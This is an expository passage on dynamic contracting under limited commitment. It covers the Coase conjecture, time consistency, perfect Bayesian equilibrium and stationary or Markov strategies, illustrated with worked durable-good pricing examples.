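# Commitment problems in dynamic contracting: limited commitment, stationary strategies and perfect Bayesian equilibrium

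## Repeated offers and what a one-period contract cannot promise

A commitment problem arises in dynamic contracting when one party makes offers to another over several periods and cannot bind herself in advance to her later offers. A shopkeeper would like her customers to believe that she will never cut her price. A regulator would like a power company to show how cheaply it can run, and would promise not to use that information against it at next year's review. The customers and the company can predict what the other side will want to do when the time comes, and they respond to that prediction instead of the promise. Game theorists study what each side then gets and how much is lost because the promise isn't binding.

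The principal (she) proposes the terms, and the agent (he) accepts or rejects them. The agent knows something about himself that the principal does not, such as how much he values a good or what it costs him to do a job. Economists call this private information his type. The principal knows only how likely each type is.

In each period, the principal makes an offer, the agent responds, and both collect that period's payoffs. Unless the relationship has ended, the principal then makes her next offer, having seen the agent's response, from which she may have learnt something. The history is everything that both have observed so far, such as past offers and responses. Both players discount future payoffs by a factor δ between 0 and 1 per period, so a payoff of 1 that arrives in *t* periods is worth δ<sup>t</sup> today. A player's continuation value is the discounted sum of payoffs he or she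 can expect from some point of the game onwards.

### A buyer worth 3 or 1

A seller owns one unit of a durable good that is worth nothing to her. The buyer values it at 3 or at 1, with equal probability, and only he knows which. If they trade at price *p* in period *t*, counting from zero, she gets δ<sup>t</sup>*p* and he gets δ<sup>t</sup>(*v* − *p*), where *v* is his value. The game ends when they trade. In *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, Doval and Skreta (2019) study the general form of this problem, with a low value, a high value, any odds between them and no last period.

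Suppose first that the seller can fix her prices permanently. If she charges 3 forever, a buyer who values the good at 3 buys at once (he is indifferent at 3, but would strictly prefer to buy at a slightly lower price), and a buyer who values it at 1 never buys. She sells with probability one half, so her expected revenue is 1.5. If she charges 1 from the start, she sells for certain and earns 1.

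A cleverer plan might seem to do better, for instance one that starts high and comes down once the keen buyer has paid. It does not, and the reason takes only a line of algebra. Let *q* be the discounted chance that the buyer worth 1 gets the good: *q* is 1 if he gets it immediately, δ if he gets it one period later, and 0 if he never does. The most he will pay for this is *q*. But the buyer worth 3 could always imitate him, pay *q* for something worth 3*q*, and keep 2*q*. To make him buy at once the seller has to leave him that much, so she can charge him at most 3 − 2*q*. Her expected revenue is therefore

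$$\tfrac12(3-2q)+\tfrac12 q = 1.5-\tfrac12 q,$$

and she does best with *q* = 0. The 2*q* is an information rent, the surplus an agent keeps because the principal does not know his type. Every sale to the low-value buyer raises the rent of the high-value one, and at these odds the rent costs her more than the sale brings in. With other numbers the same calculation favours the high price whenever the probability of the high value, multiplied by that value, exceeds the low value.

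*Intertemporal Price Discrimination with Stochastic Values* recounts Nancy Stokey's 1979 argument that a monopolist who can commit to a sequence of prices charges the monopoly price in every period, and so makes all her sales in the first instant. The result is surprising because she could have scheduled price cuts for the distant future to gain some extra customers.

Now suppose the seller cannot fix later prices in advance. She asks 3 in the first period and the buyer refuses. If a buyer who values the good at 3 would have accepted, she now knows that this buyer values it at 1. Keeping the price at 3 would earn her nothing and cutting it to 1 would earn her 1, so she cuts it. A buyer who values the good at 3 anticipates this. He gains nothing by buying at 3, while waiting one period for the cut gives him 2δ, or 1.8 if δ is 0.9. He therefore refuses as well, and the seller loses the 1.5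 she was counting on. Announcing on the first day that the price will stay at 3 does not help her, because it does not change what she will want to do after a refusal.

Part of what the seller loses without commitment goes to the buyer. The good is worth 2 to the buyer on average. A seller who keeps the price at 3 forever earns 1.5 on average, and the remaining 0.5 is lost because a buyer who values the good at 1 never buys it. Limited commitment is primarily a problem for the principal, and whether it also hurts the agent or reduces their combined surplus varies from model to model.

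### Why the best plan stops being the best

Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, imagined a single owner of all the land in the United States. In VoxEU's retelling, competing owners would sell all the land at some price, while a profit-maximizing monopolist would sell less at a higher price. But she would then still hold the unsold land, and would gain by selling another piece at a lower price, and then another. Buyers who expect this will not pay the high price to begin with. The Coase conjecture, in its usual form, is that a seller loses essentially all her monopoly power if she can change her price very often.

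Land is the textbook case, but the argument also covers goods that aren't physical. *Durable Goods Monopoly with Free Disposal* (2025) applies it to data brokers, who sell lists of consumers to firms that want to set prices. Consumers' tastes change slowly, and a second copy of the same profile is of no use to the firm, so a dataset behaves much like a durable good. When a firm turns down an offer, the broker revises her estimate of what the firm would pay and adjusts her next offer, so her current offer competes with her later ones.

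Five years after Coase, two macroeconomists gave the general version. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, considered a policymaker who chooses policies π₁ and π₂ in two periods while the public chooses actions *x*₁ and *x*₂. All agree on the objective, *S*(*x*₁, *x*₂, π₁, π₂). The public looks ahead, so its first action depends on both policies, *x*₁ = *X*₁(π₁, π₂), and its second on everything that came before, *x*₂ = *X*₂(*x*₁, π₁, π₂). A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes *x*₁ as given, and chooses so that

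$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

A policymaker who fixes π₂ at the start has one more effect to reckon with, because the public's first action responds to what it expects. She adds to the left-hand side the term

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

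The two choices coincide only when this term is zero, that is, when either the later policy has no influence on earlier behaviour or the earlier behaviour does not matter. In the seller's case, π₂ corresponds to tomorrow's price and *x*₁ to the buyer's decision today. A high price tomorrow is useful to the seller only because it gets the buyer to buy today. Once tomorrow comes, the buyer has already made today's decision, so the seller no longer has a reason to keep the price high.

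Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same principle. They show that the best plan is generally not consistent. A policymaker who reconsiders every period ignores the effect of her present choice on decisions that people made earlier, when they were guessing what she would do. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem is not short-sightedness, since she weighs the entire future correctly.

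In Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, it is best that nobody builds houses on the plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. If the government merely announces that it will build no dams, people build houses anyway because they know it will protect them once they have moved in, and it then builds the dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both the houses and the dams. Patents raise a similar problem. Once somebody has invented something, letting everyone use it freely is efficient, but people would invent less if they knew the government reasoned that way. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the 2004 economics Nobel Prize singled out this problem of time consistency as the key insight of their paper.

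Dewatripont and Maskin's *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (1990) later distinguished two reasons why parties stop wanting what they agreed. They learn things as time passes, and some decisions cannot be undone. To illustrate the second, the paper describes a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday morning the studying is over, and teacher and pupils would all rather cancel the test. Pupils who expect this may not study. Both reasons apply to the sale of a durable good. Once a buyer refuses an offer, the seller knows more about what kind of buyer he is, and the prospect of a high future price can no longer influence that decision.

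The waste can be large even under the best available rule. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) discusses a buyer and a seller whose private values are each drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The rule that yields the largest expected gains has them trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by more than a quarter. With probability 7/32, or about 22 per cent, their offers reveal a smaller gain from trade, and the rule forbids them to trade then or later. It doesn't explain why they would comply once they know that both could gain.

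### Four degrees of commitment

Coase's seller only names prices. The contract models of the 1980s allowed richer agreements, which raised the question of what the principal can and cannot commit to. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, analysed a regulator who pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator observes the project's cost but not how much of it is due to the firm's natural efficiency and how much to its effort. They built on Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), which allowed only two types of firm and payments that were linear in the outcome. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, studied a buyer with a private value under both short-term contracts and long-term contracts that the parties can renegotiate. One can sort the assumptions in this literature into four degrees of commitment.

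Under full commitment, the principal fixes all present and future terms at the start and cannot revise them, even when both parties want to. Laffont and Tirole's regulator then offers the same payment scheme in both periods, in effect promising to ignore in the second what she learned from the firm's first-period costs. This assumption is demanding because, in the seller example, somebody would have to stop the seller from selling at 1 to a buyer who is willing to pay it.

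A long-term contract that can be changed only by mutual consent protects each party from changes the other wants, but not from changes they both come to want. Dewatripont and Maskin note that the law works roughly this way, since courts do not usually stop two parties from replacing an old contract with a new one. They argue that if the original contract could cover every contingency, the freedom to renegotiate can only hurt the parties, judged from the outset, because any change worth making could already have been included. The temptation to renegotiate is common. Laffont and Tirole (1990) report in *Adverse selection and renegotiation in procurement* that Dewatripont had shown that the best long-term contracts under private information are generally not time-consistent. A renegotiable contract is still worth having for an agent who fears that his terms will get worse, because nobody can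 worsen them without his consent. It is of little use to a seller who wants to hold her price at 3, since the buyer will welcome the price cut she is tempted to make.

A spot contract binds the principal for the current period only, leaving her free to offer any terms in the next. Most authors mean this by limited commitment. Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, define it this way and allow the principal to choose any rules of trade within a period. Laffont and Tirole give two reasons why a principal might be unable to commit for longer. A government cannot bind its successor, and private contracts are costly to write and cannot easily describe the future in advance, so they leave some decisions to one party's discretion. The term "short-term" can also cover contracts that the parties can renegotiate, which Salanie and Rey (1996), in *On the Value of Commitment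 with Asymmetric Information*, distinguish from spot contracts. They find that these renegotiable contracts can be as efficient as long-term contracts that are renegotiation-proof.

Finally, a contract may not bind even within the period. In the usual durable-good model, the seller names a price and a buyer who accepts it gets the good. *Dynamic monopoly with relational incentives* (Wolitzky, 2010) adds a step in which the seller takes the money and then decides whether to deliver. If delivery costs her anything and there is only one buyer, she keeps the good because she has no later sales to lose. The buyer foresees this, so they never trade. With many buyers, she may deliver to protect later sales. The fear of losing those customers can also keep her from cutting prices, so a patient seller with less power to commit may earn more profit.

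How much the seller's profit differs across these cases depends on whether she sells or rents out the good. Liang, in lecture notes also titled *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, ranks her profits in Hart and Tirole's model when the number of periods is finite and the odds favour the high price, as in the example above. If she sells a durable good, she earns the most with full commitment, and earns the same smaller amount with either spot contracts or a renegotiable long-term contract. If she rents the good out each period to a buyer she recognises, she again earns that smaller amount with the renegotiable contract, but even less with spot contracts. A renter who reveals that he is keen will face a higher rent for as long as the relationship lasts, so he has more reason to hide it than somebody who buys once.

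### What an answer has to settle

When the principal loses her commitment under spot contracts, we need to know how much profit she loses, whether the agent gains it, and whether trade is delayed or fails to happen. The example shows that she cannot earn 1.5 if the buyer who values the good at 3 expects an immediate price cut to 1, but it does not yet show what she earns instead or whether he is right to expect the cut.

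Part of the difficulty is deciding which strategies to consider. A seller with no last period might hold her price at 3 because she fears that a single cut would convince the buyer that more were coming. Her price would then depend on the whole history, including details that don't affect what the good is worth to anyone. Alternatively, her price might depend only on how likely she now thinks it is that the buyer has the high value. These two kinds of strategy can lead to very different profits, and Doval and Skreta point out that the principal's best outcome over an infinite horizon often depends on the first kind.

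We still need to specify what the seller may believe after a refusal. She cut her price because she took the refusal as proof of a low value, which was sound only if the buyer with value 3 would have accepted. If he refuses too, she learns nothing from a refusal and is back to even odds. At those odds, 3 is still the best price for a seller with one offer left, and a buyer who expects 3 again has no reason to wait. Her next price therefore depends on her belief, which depends on how each type of buyer behaves, which in turn depends on her next price.

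## Perfect Bayesian equilibrium: optimal play after every history, and beliefs from Bayes' rule

Game theorists deal with this circle by solving for behaviour and beliefs at the same time. An assessment consists of a strategy, or complete plan of action, for every player, with a separate one for each type of agent, together with the principal's beliefs about the agent's type after every possible history. Both strategies and beliefs must cover histories that the players never intend to reach, such as a refusal of a price that every type meant to accept, because what would happen after such a history determines whether any player wants to bring it about.

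A perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) is an assessment that meets two conditions. The first is sequential rationality, which requires each player's strategy to be optimal from every history onwards, given that player's beliefs and the other side's strategy. The second is that beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. *Sequential Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1983) was an early use of the concept to solve a two-period bargaining game in which each player's actions convey information that the opponent then uses.

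*More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026), which studies whether having many goods to sell can make up for a lack of commitment, states both conditions for a seller facing a privately informed buyer. At every history where the seller moves, no other strategy would earn her more from then on. The same holds for every type of buyer whenever he responds, even to an offer the seller was never going to make. The seller starts with the true odds of each buyer type and updates them after each response.

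In the running example, call the buyer who values the good at 3 the high type and the buyer who values it at 1 the low type. Let μ be the probability that the seller attaches to the high type before he responds to her offer. Let *b*₃ and *b*₁ be the probabilities with which the high and the low type, following their strategies, give the response she then observes. Her new belief is

$$\mu'=\frac{\mu\,b_3}{\mu\,b_3+(1-\mu)\,b_1}.$$

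The same formula applies after an acceptance or a refusal. Suppose the seller initially thinks the two types are equally likely, the high type accepts half the time and the low type never accepts. After an acceptance, *b*₃ is ½ and *b*₁ is 0, so the seller is certain she is facing the high type. After a refusal, *b*₃ is ½ and *b*₁ is 1, so her belief that she is facing the high type falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Whitmeyer writes the rule without a fraction, as μ*b*₃ = πμ′, where π is the denominator above, the total probability of the response. If neither type ever gives that response, both sides are zero for any μ′, so the rule allows the seller any belief.

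The one-shot deviation principle reduces checking sequential rationality to checking that no player can gain by changing one action at one history and returning to the original strategy afterwards. In a game with a last period, a player who departs from the strategy at several points can drop the last departure without loss if it brings no gain by itself, then drop the one before it, and so on until none is left. With no last period, the principle still holds as long as discounting makes the distant future negligible. Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, derives it from the condition that a player's own action must not change what that player believes about the others. Without this condition, a seller could evaluate tomorrow's price using one set of probabilities today and another tomorrow, although she had learnt nothing in between.

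### Two chances to sell

Now suppose the seller has two chances to sell, one period apart, and δ is 0.9. With full commitment she would charge 3 both times and earn 1.5.

A Nash equilibrium can give the seller the same amount. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, but only as judged from the start of the game. Suppose the seller plans to charge 3 in both periods, the high type plans to buy at once, and the low type plans to refuse every price, however low. The seller cannot improve on 1.5, because the low type would refuse any lower price. The buyer cannot improve on zero, because the price never falls below 3. These plans therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

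The arrangement depends on a threat that the low type would not carry out. Sequential rationality requires him to accept any last-period price below 1, such as 0.10. The seller would therefore again cut the price to 1 after a refusal, and the high type would prefer to wait for that cut, so the outcome is not a PBE.

To find an equilibrium, we work backward from the last period, when each type accepts any price up to his value.[^1] If the seller then believes that she faces the high type with probability μ′, she expects to earn 3μ′ by charging 3 and 1 by charging 1. She therefore charges 3 if μ′ is above 1/3 and 1 if it is below, and she is indifferent at 1/3.

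Since the last price is never below 1, the low type gains nothing by waiting. He accepts an opening price below 1 and refuses one above it. The high type can gain at most 1.8 by waiting, which is what he gets if the price is certain to fall to 1. So he accepts any opening price below 1.2, which leaves him more than 1.8. At exactly 1.2 he is indifferent. If his strategy is to accept, a refusal proves that the buyer is the low type, and the seller charges 1 a period later. Her revenue is then ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.9 = 1.05, the same as in the full-commitment calculation for a plan that serves the low type one period late (1.5 − ½*q* with *q* = 0.9).

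At prices between 1.2 and 3, the high type must randomise. If he were sure to accept, the seller would cut her price to 1 after a refusal, so he would rather wait. If he were sure to refuse, she would charge 3 again, so he would rather buy now. He will randomise only if buying and waiting are equally good for him, which requires the seller to cut her price with a probability strictly between zero and one. She will do that only if, after a refusal, she believes he is the high type with probability exactly 1/3. By the formula above, he must therefore accept with probability one half.

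The seller's probability of cutting the price, *x*, follows from his indifference. Buying at *p* gives him 3 − *p* and waiting gives him 1.8*x*, so *x* = (3 − *p*)/1.8. Her revenue is easier to find. With probability one quarter she sells at once for *p*, and otherwise she reaches the last period with a belief of 1/3, where either price earns her 1. In total she gets

$$\tfrac14\,p+\tfrac34\times 0.9 = \tfrac14\,p+0.675.$$

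Revenue rises with *p* up to a price of 3, where it is 1.425. At that price *x* is zero: after a refusal the seller charges 3 again.[^2]

| Opening price | High type | Belief in the high type after a refusal | Second price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts, as does the low type | open | not needed | 1 |
| 1.2 | accepts | 0 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 2.1 | accepts with probability ½ | 1/3 | 1 or 3, with equal probability | 1.2 |
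| 3 | accepts with probability ½ | 1/3 | 3 | 1.425 |
| above 3 | refuses | 1/2 | 3 | 1.35 |

In the PBE, the seller opens at 3, the high type buys with probability one half, and the seller holds her price at 3 after a refusal. No player gains from a one-shot deviation. After a refusal of 3, the seller cannot gain by cutting her price, since both prices earn her 1. The high type gets a payoff of zero whether he buys now or later, and the low type would lose by buying at 3. No other opening price in the table earns the seller more.

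Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014) note in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* that models of this sort also describe a seller facing a crowd of buyers whose values follow the same distribution. The buyer's coin toss over a purchase then represents half of the high types buying on the first day and half on the second. Enough of them must wait that the seller would still rather charge them 3 than sell to everyone who is left at 1.

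Without commitment, the seller loses only 0.075, and none of it goes to the buyer. The entire loss comes from delay, because with probability one quarter a sale worth 3 takes place a period late and loses a tenth of its value. The low type still never gets the good. In equilibrium a refusal does not prove that the buyer's value is low, though the high type was right that the seller would cut her price if it did.

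For any δ, opening at 3 earns the seller 0.75 + 0.75δ, while the revealing plan, which opens at 3 − 2δ, earns her 1.5 − 0.5δ. The two are equal at δ = 0.6. If δ is lower, later sales are worth so little to her that she prefers the revealing plan, which sells to the high type at once and then cuts the price for the low type.

### What weaker concepts let through

Subgame perfection, the usual way to rule out empty threats, requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame starts at a point that the player on the move can identify exactly, and includes everything that can follow. Private information leaves few such points. Manea (2010) observes in the lecture notes *14.126 Game Theory* that in multi-stage games of this kind the only proper subgame is the whole game, so the requirement adds nothing to Nash equilibrium. The sale is a small exception, because the buyer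 knows everything when he gives his last answer, and that answer ends the game. Subgame perfection therefore stops the low type from refusing 0.10. But it doesn't test the seller's second price, which she chooses without knowing the buyer's value, or the buyer's answer to the first price.

Suppose the seller opens at 4, everyone refuses, and she sells to the high type for 3 in the second period, earning 1.35. She doesn't open lower because the high type threatens to refuse any opening price above 1. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium even though the threat is empty. At an opening price of 1.10, the high type would get 1.90 by buying and at most 1.80 by waiting.

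Weak PBE adds sequential rationality at every history, but imposes Bayes' rule only on the equilibrium path. This removes the threat to refuse 1.10, yet the seller may still open at 4 and earn 1.35. If she opened at 2.90 instead, both types would refuse, the high type because he expects a cut to 1. She would make that cut because the refusal would leave her certain that the buyer is the low type. But a refusal by both types is uninformative, so her belief should stay at 1/2 and she should charge 3. Weak PBE permits the mistaken belief because she never opens at 2.90 in the proposed equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not apply after that offer.

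A full PBE excludes this belief by treating the offer and the response separately. The seller does not know the buyer's value, so her choice of price cannot reveal anything about it. Her belief therefore stays the same after she announces a price, even if her strategy did not call for that price. Bayes' rule then applies to the buyer's response as usual. Game theorists call this condition "no signalling what you don't know", and Whitmeyer includes it in the definition.

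*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when beliefs after unexpected choices are unrestricted. A claim is true or false with equal probability. A sender, who doesn't know which, chooses a test of the claim, and a receiver sees the test and its result before deciding whether to act. Her payoff from acting is 1 if the claim is true and −2 if it is false, and the sender wants her to act in either case. His best test is always positive for a true claim and positive half the time for a false one. A positive result then makes the claim true with probability 2/3, just enough for her to act, and she acts three times in four. But in one weak PBE the sender chooses a perfectly accurate test, and she acts only half the time. He avoids the better test because, if he chose it, she would believe the claim was false even after a positive result. That belief is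 unreasonable because the sender doesn't know whether the claim is true, so his choice of test can't reveal it.

*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) gives the standard definition for finite games in which players see each other's actions and their types are independent. Watson summarizes its restrictions on beliefs as three requirements. First, what others believe about a player's type after a given period depends only on the earlier public history and that player's own action in the period. Second, players update their beliefs from one period to the next by Bayes' rule where it applies, including after a surprise, when weak PBE does not require it. Third, beliefs about different players' types remain independent.

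Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982) imposes similar restrictions in a different way. They assume that every player makes every possible mistake with some small probability, so every history is possible and Bayes' rule always applies. They then let these probabilities shrink to zero and admit only the beliefs that remain in the limit. Because a seller cannot tell the two types of buyer apart, she is equally likely to name 2.90 by mistake with either, so her mistake reveals nothing about the buyer's type. Manea prefers sequential equilibrium because different authors attach different conditions to PBE. A practical drawback for studying pricing is that Kreps and Wilson's definition covers finite games, whereas a price can usually be any number. Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, extended the idea to infinite sets of actions, but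 Watson finds that applied economists mostly still use PBE, sometimes without defining it.

Battigalli is blunter, calling the state of the definitions a "mess" and saying that no notion of PBE is universally accepted. Much of the disagreement is about games with three or more players. When one player does something unexpected, definitions differ on whether two onlookers must draw the same conclusion about that player's type, and on whether a surprising move by one onlooker may change what the other believes about that type. Neither issue arises when one uninformed principal faces one informed agent, since only the principal has anything to infer, so definitions in this literature can be short. Li (2026), in *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment*, for instance, requires sequential rationality and beliefs that come from Bayes' rule "whenever possible".

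### Responses that no type was going to give

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule "whenever possible," but no version of it fully determines beliefs when the rule cannot be applied. For example, if the strategies have every type accept an offer and the agent refuses it, Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. The principal still needs a belief to decide what to offer next, and the definition leaves the theorist free to choose it.

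A signalling game by Cho and Kreps, recounted by Manea, shows that this freedom can decide the outcome. A man is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp with probability 0.1, and a bully who would like to fight only wimps watches him order breakfast. The surly type prefers beer and the wimp prefers quiche. Having his favourite breakfast is worth 1 to either type, and a fight costs him 2. Both types order beer in one equilibrium and quiche in another. In the quiche equilibrium, the surly type gives up beer because the bully would probably fight anyone who ordered it. This requires the bully to believe that someone who unexpectedly orders beer is at least as likely to be a wimp as to be surly. PBE and sequential equilibrium both allow this belief, although it is implausible because the wimp already gets his favourite breakfast without a fight and could not gain by ordering beer. Ruling it out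 requires a further assumption about how people interpret unexpected actions, for example that they attribute them to a type who could have gained from them.

The same thing can happen in bargaining if the informed side makes offers. Suppose we change the running example so that the buyer has the high value with probability only one quarter and names the first price. If the seller refuses, she names the second and last price. At her initial belief she would charge 1 in the last period, which is worth 0.9 to her today, so she has reason to accept any offer of 0.9 or more. Yet there is a PBE in which both types offer 0.95. If the buyer offered 0.92 instead, the seller would conclude that he had the high value, refuse, and charge him 3, so neither type makes that offer. The same reasoning supports any price from 0.9 to 1, and the seller's revenue depends on what she would think after an offer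 that nobody makes. Ausubel and colleagues call this "threatening with beliefs" and report that it can sustain a wide variety of outcomes in alternating-offer games.

When only the seller makes offers, the buyer has far fewer ways to surprise her, because he can only accept or refuse. Her own offers tell her nothing about him. In the single sale, an acceptance ends the game, so only her belief after a refusal matters. In the two-period example, the low type refuses every opening price above 1, so a refusal of such a price has positive probability and Bayes' rule applies. It can fail only after a refusal of 1 or less. Whatever the seller then believed, her last price would be between 1 and 3. The low type could not gain by waiting for that price, and the high type would give up a gain of at least 2 for one worth at most 1.8. Bayes' rule therefore may not determine the seller's belief after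 such a refusal, but the belief does not affect what anyone does.

Ausubel and colleagues state a more general result, due to Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985), that makes refusals easy to interpret. When the uninformed seller makes all the offers, any price that one type is willing to accept is strictly attractive to every type with a higher value, because higher types lose more from delay. High-value buyers therefore buy first, so a refusal either removes values from the top of the range that the seller considers possible, making her more pessimistic, or leaves her beliefs unchanged.

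There can be more than one equilibrium even when the model restricts who makes the offers. Without a last period, backward induction has no starting point, and Ausubel and colleagues point out that players can then condition their behaviour on the past in ways that support many outcomes, all consistent with Bayes' rule.

[^1]: The buyer must also accept a price equal to his value. If he refused it, the seller would have no best price, because he would accept any price below his value and there is no highest such price.

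[^2]: At an opening price of exactly 3, the high type would also be willing to accept with probability less than one half. But the seller could then earn more by opening slightly below 3, where he accepts with probability one half, and again she would have no best price.

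## Stationary strategies: definitions and the reasons for restricting attention to them

Many economists consider only equilibria in which the players ignore most of the past. *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly* (Ausubel and Deneckere, 1989) shows that, without this restriction, a seller who can change her price very often may earn anything between zero and the full monopoly profit, depending on the equilibrium. The result holds when the buyer's value may be arbitrarily close to the seller's cost. Authors call the restricted equilibria "stationary" or "Markov", but they give these words several different meanings.

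### Four things that can be stationary

"Stationary" can describe a setting in which the game ahead looks the same from every period, which is possible only if there is no last period. Mekonnen, Murra-Anton and Pakzad-Hurson (2024) study such a setting in *Persuaded Search*. An employer considers one job candidate per period and can buy a test of that candidate from an information broker. Each candidate's quality is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so a test of one candidate reveals nothing about the next, and the employer and the broker face the same situation each period. The sale to a buyer who values the good at 3 or 1 is different even if it has no last period, because a refusal can change the seller's beliefs about the buyer's value.

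The word "stationary" can also describe the contracts that the parties actually sign. The broker might sell the same test at the same price in every period, either because she would charge that price whatever had happened before or because the employer would never buy from her again if she raised it. An observer would see the same contracts in both cases, since the cases differ only in what the players would do after events that do not occur.

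A stationary strategy prescribes the same behaviour after every history, including histories that the equilibrium rules out. Mekonnen and colleagues use this definition, so the broker in their model offers her usual contract even after the employer has unexpectedly turned it down ten times.

A Markov strategy lets behaviour depend on the past only through a state, which records whatever still matters for future payoffs. The state may be physical, such as a firm's capacity, or it may be a belief. A seller's strategy can therefore be Markov even if she keeps lowering her price as she becomes less hopeful about the buyer.

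A Markov strategy may also depend on the date, even in an unchanging setting. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games*, give an example with three people, two of whom can form a partnership. The first person's favourite partner is the second, the second's is the third, and the third's is the first. In every period, one of them is picked at random to make a proposal. If he proposes to his favourite and the favourite accepts, he gets 9, the favourite gets 3, the third person gets nothing and the game ends. Each person's expected payoff before the pick is therefore 4 in a period in which such proposals succeed.

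Suppose δ is 0.8. If the next period's proposal will succeed, refusing today is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the favourite turns down the 3. If the next proposal will fail and the one after it will succeed, refusing is worth only 0.64 × 4 = 2.56, so he accepts. In one equilibrium, therefore, proposals succeed in odd-numbered periods and fail in even-numbered ones. These strategies are Markov but not stationary, because they differ between periods that are otherwise identical.

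### Stationarity in the sale of a durable good

In the durable-good literature, "stationary" has a narrower meaning that goes back to *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson, 1985). The paper calls an equilibrium stationary for the consumers if a consumer's decision to accept or refuse depends only on the current price. The price may still fall from period to period.

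One of their examples amounts to the running example with no last period and δ = ½. The low type accepts any price up to 1. We can picture the high type as tossing a coin before the game starts and accepting any price up to 2.50 if it lands heads, or up to 2 if it lands tails. In equilibrium, the seller opens at 2, the high type buys whichever way the coin fell, and the seller charges 1 after a refusal. She earns ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ × 1 = 1.25, compared with 1.5 under full commitment.

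The highest price the high type will accept is the same in every period, whatever the seller believes about him. As Ausubel and colleagues explain, a Markov strategy would require him to behave the same way only after histories that leave the seller with the same belief. He could then accept a price of 2 when she thinks he has the high value with probability 1/3, but refuse it when she thinks the probability is 1/2. Stationarity rules this out, so it is the stronger condition. In particular, the buyer cannot bargain harder just because the seller has become more optimistic.

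A buyer can ignore the seller's belief and still respond optimally. He compares today's price with the prices that would follow a refusal, which depend on which types would then remain. If today's price is lower than every earlier one, every type whose limit is at least that high will buy, so the remaining types depend only on today's price and the buyer can ignore earlier prices.

This definition restricts only the buyer. Suppose the seller deviates from her strategy by opening at 2.20. The high type accepts if his limit is 2.50, so after a refusal she believes that he has the high value with probability 1/3. At that belief she is indifferent between charging 1 immediately and charging 2 first. For the high type to be indifferent between accepting and refusing 2.20, she must choose 1 with probability 0.6. If she had opened at 2.40, her belief would be the same, but that probability would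 have to be 0.2. Her second price thus depends on her first, even though the first no longer affects anyone's payoff. The seller's strategy is therefore not Markov if the state is her belief alone, although the buyer's satisfies a stronger condition than the Markov property. Ausubel and colleagues report that the literature calls stationary equilibria "strong-Markov" if they never require such randomisation after a deviation, and "weak-Markov" if they may.

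When the buyer can also make offers, stationarity imposes two more conditions. First, his offers may depend only on the seller's current belief. Second, when the seller rejects one of his offers on the equilibrium path, her belief may change only by losing its highest remaining values. Ausubel and colleagues consider this very strong, because it severely limits what a buyer can signal through his offers. But it still permits "threatening with beliefs".

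### Deviations may still depend on history

A stationary equilibrium must still be sequentially rational against every alternative, including plans that depend on the whole history. The seller in the example could ask 3 for twenty periods to try to convince the buyer that she is stubborn. She would sell nothing, because he refuses 3 no matter how often she has asked for it. If she opened at 2.50, she would sell with probability one quarter and otherwise have a prospect worth 1 a period later. Her expected payoff would be ¼ × 2.50 + ¾ × ½ × 1 = 1, which is less than 1.25.

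Profitable deviations are easy to check for in an unchanging setting. If the other player behaves the same way after every history, a player faces the same decision problem in every period, so a more complicated plan can do no better than the best stationary strategy. The same reasoning applies to Markov strategies, except that the best reply may depend on the current state.

The restriction excludes equilibria in which both players take the past into account, including some that the principal would prefer. Theorists have offered several reasons for setting those equilibria aside.

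### Bygones, simplicity and sharp predictions

One reason to restrict attention to stationary strategies is that past events should not influence behaviour if they have no effect on future payoffs. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, express this as "bygones are bygones". If players have the same choices and the same preferences over what can still happen in two situations, they should act alike in both, however they got there. Subgame perfection, by contrast, allows players to cooperate in one situation and fight in another that differs only in its history.

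But a past event can matter just because other people treat it as important. If an agent works hard only for a principal who has kept her word, the principal has good reason to care about her record. Maskin and Tirole call this "bootstrapping", meaning that each player conditions on something only because the others do. They don't regard it as irrational, and they present Markov behaviour as the opposite extreme, equally worth studying. The bygones principle is therefore better understood as a hypothesis about how people coordinate than as a requirement of rationality. It is more plausible between strangers than in long relationships, where the parties have had time to develop expectations about each other.

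Another reason is simplicity. Maskin and Tirole argue that Markov strategies are the simplest ones consistent with rational play, because they depend on as few variables as possible. A model with fewer variables is also easier to simulate and has fewer parameters to estimate from data.

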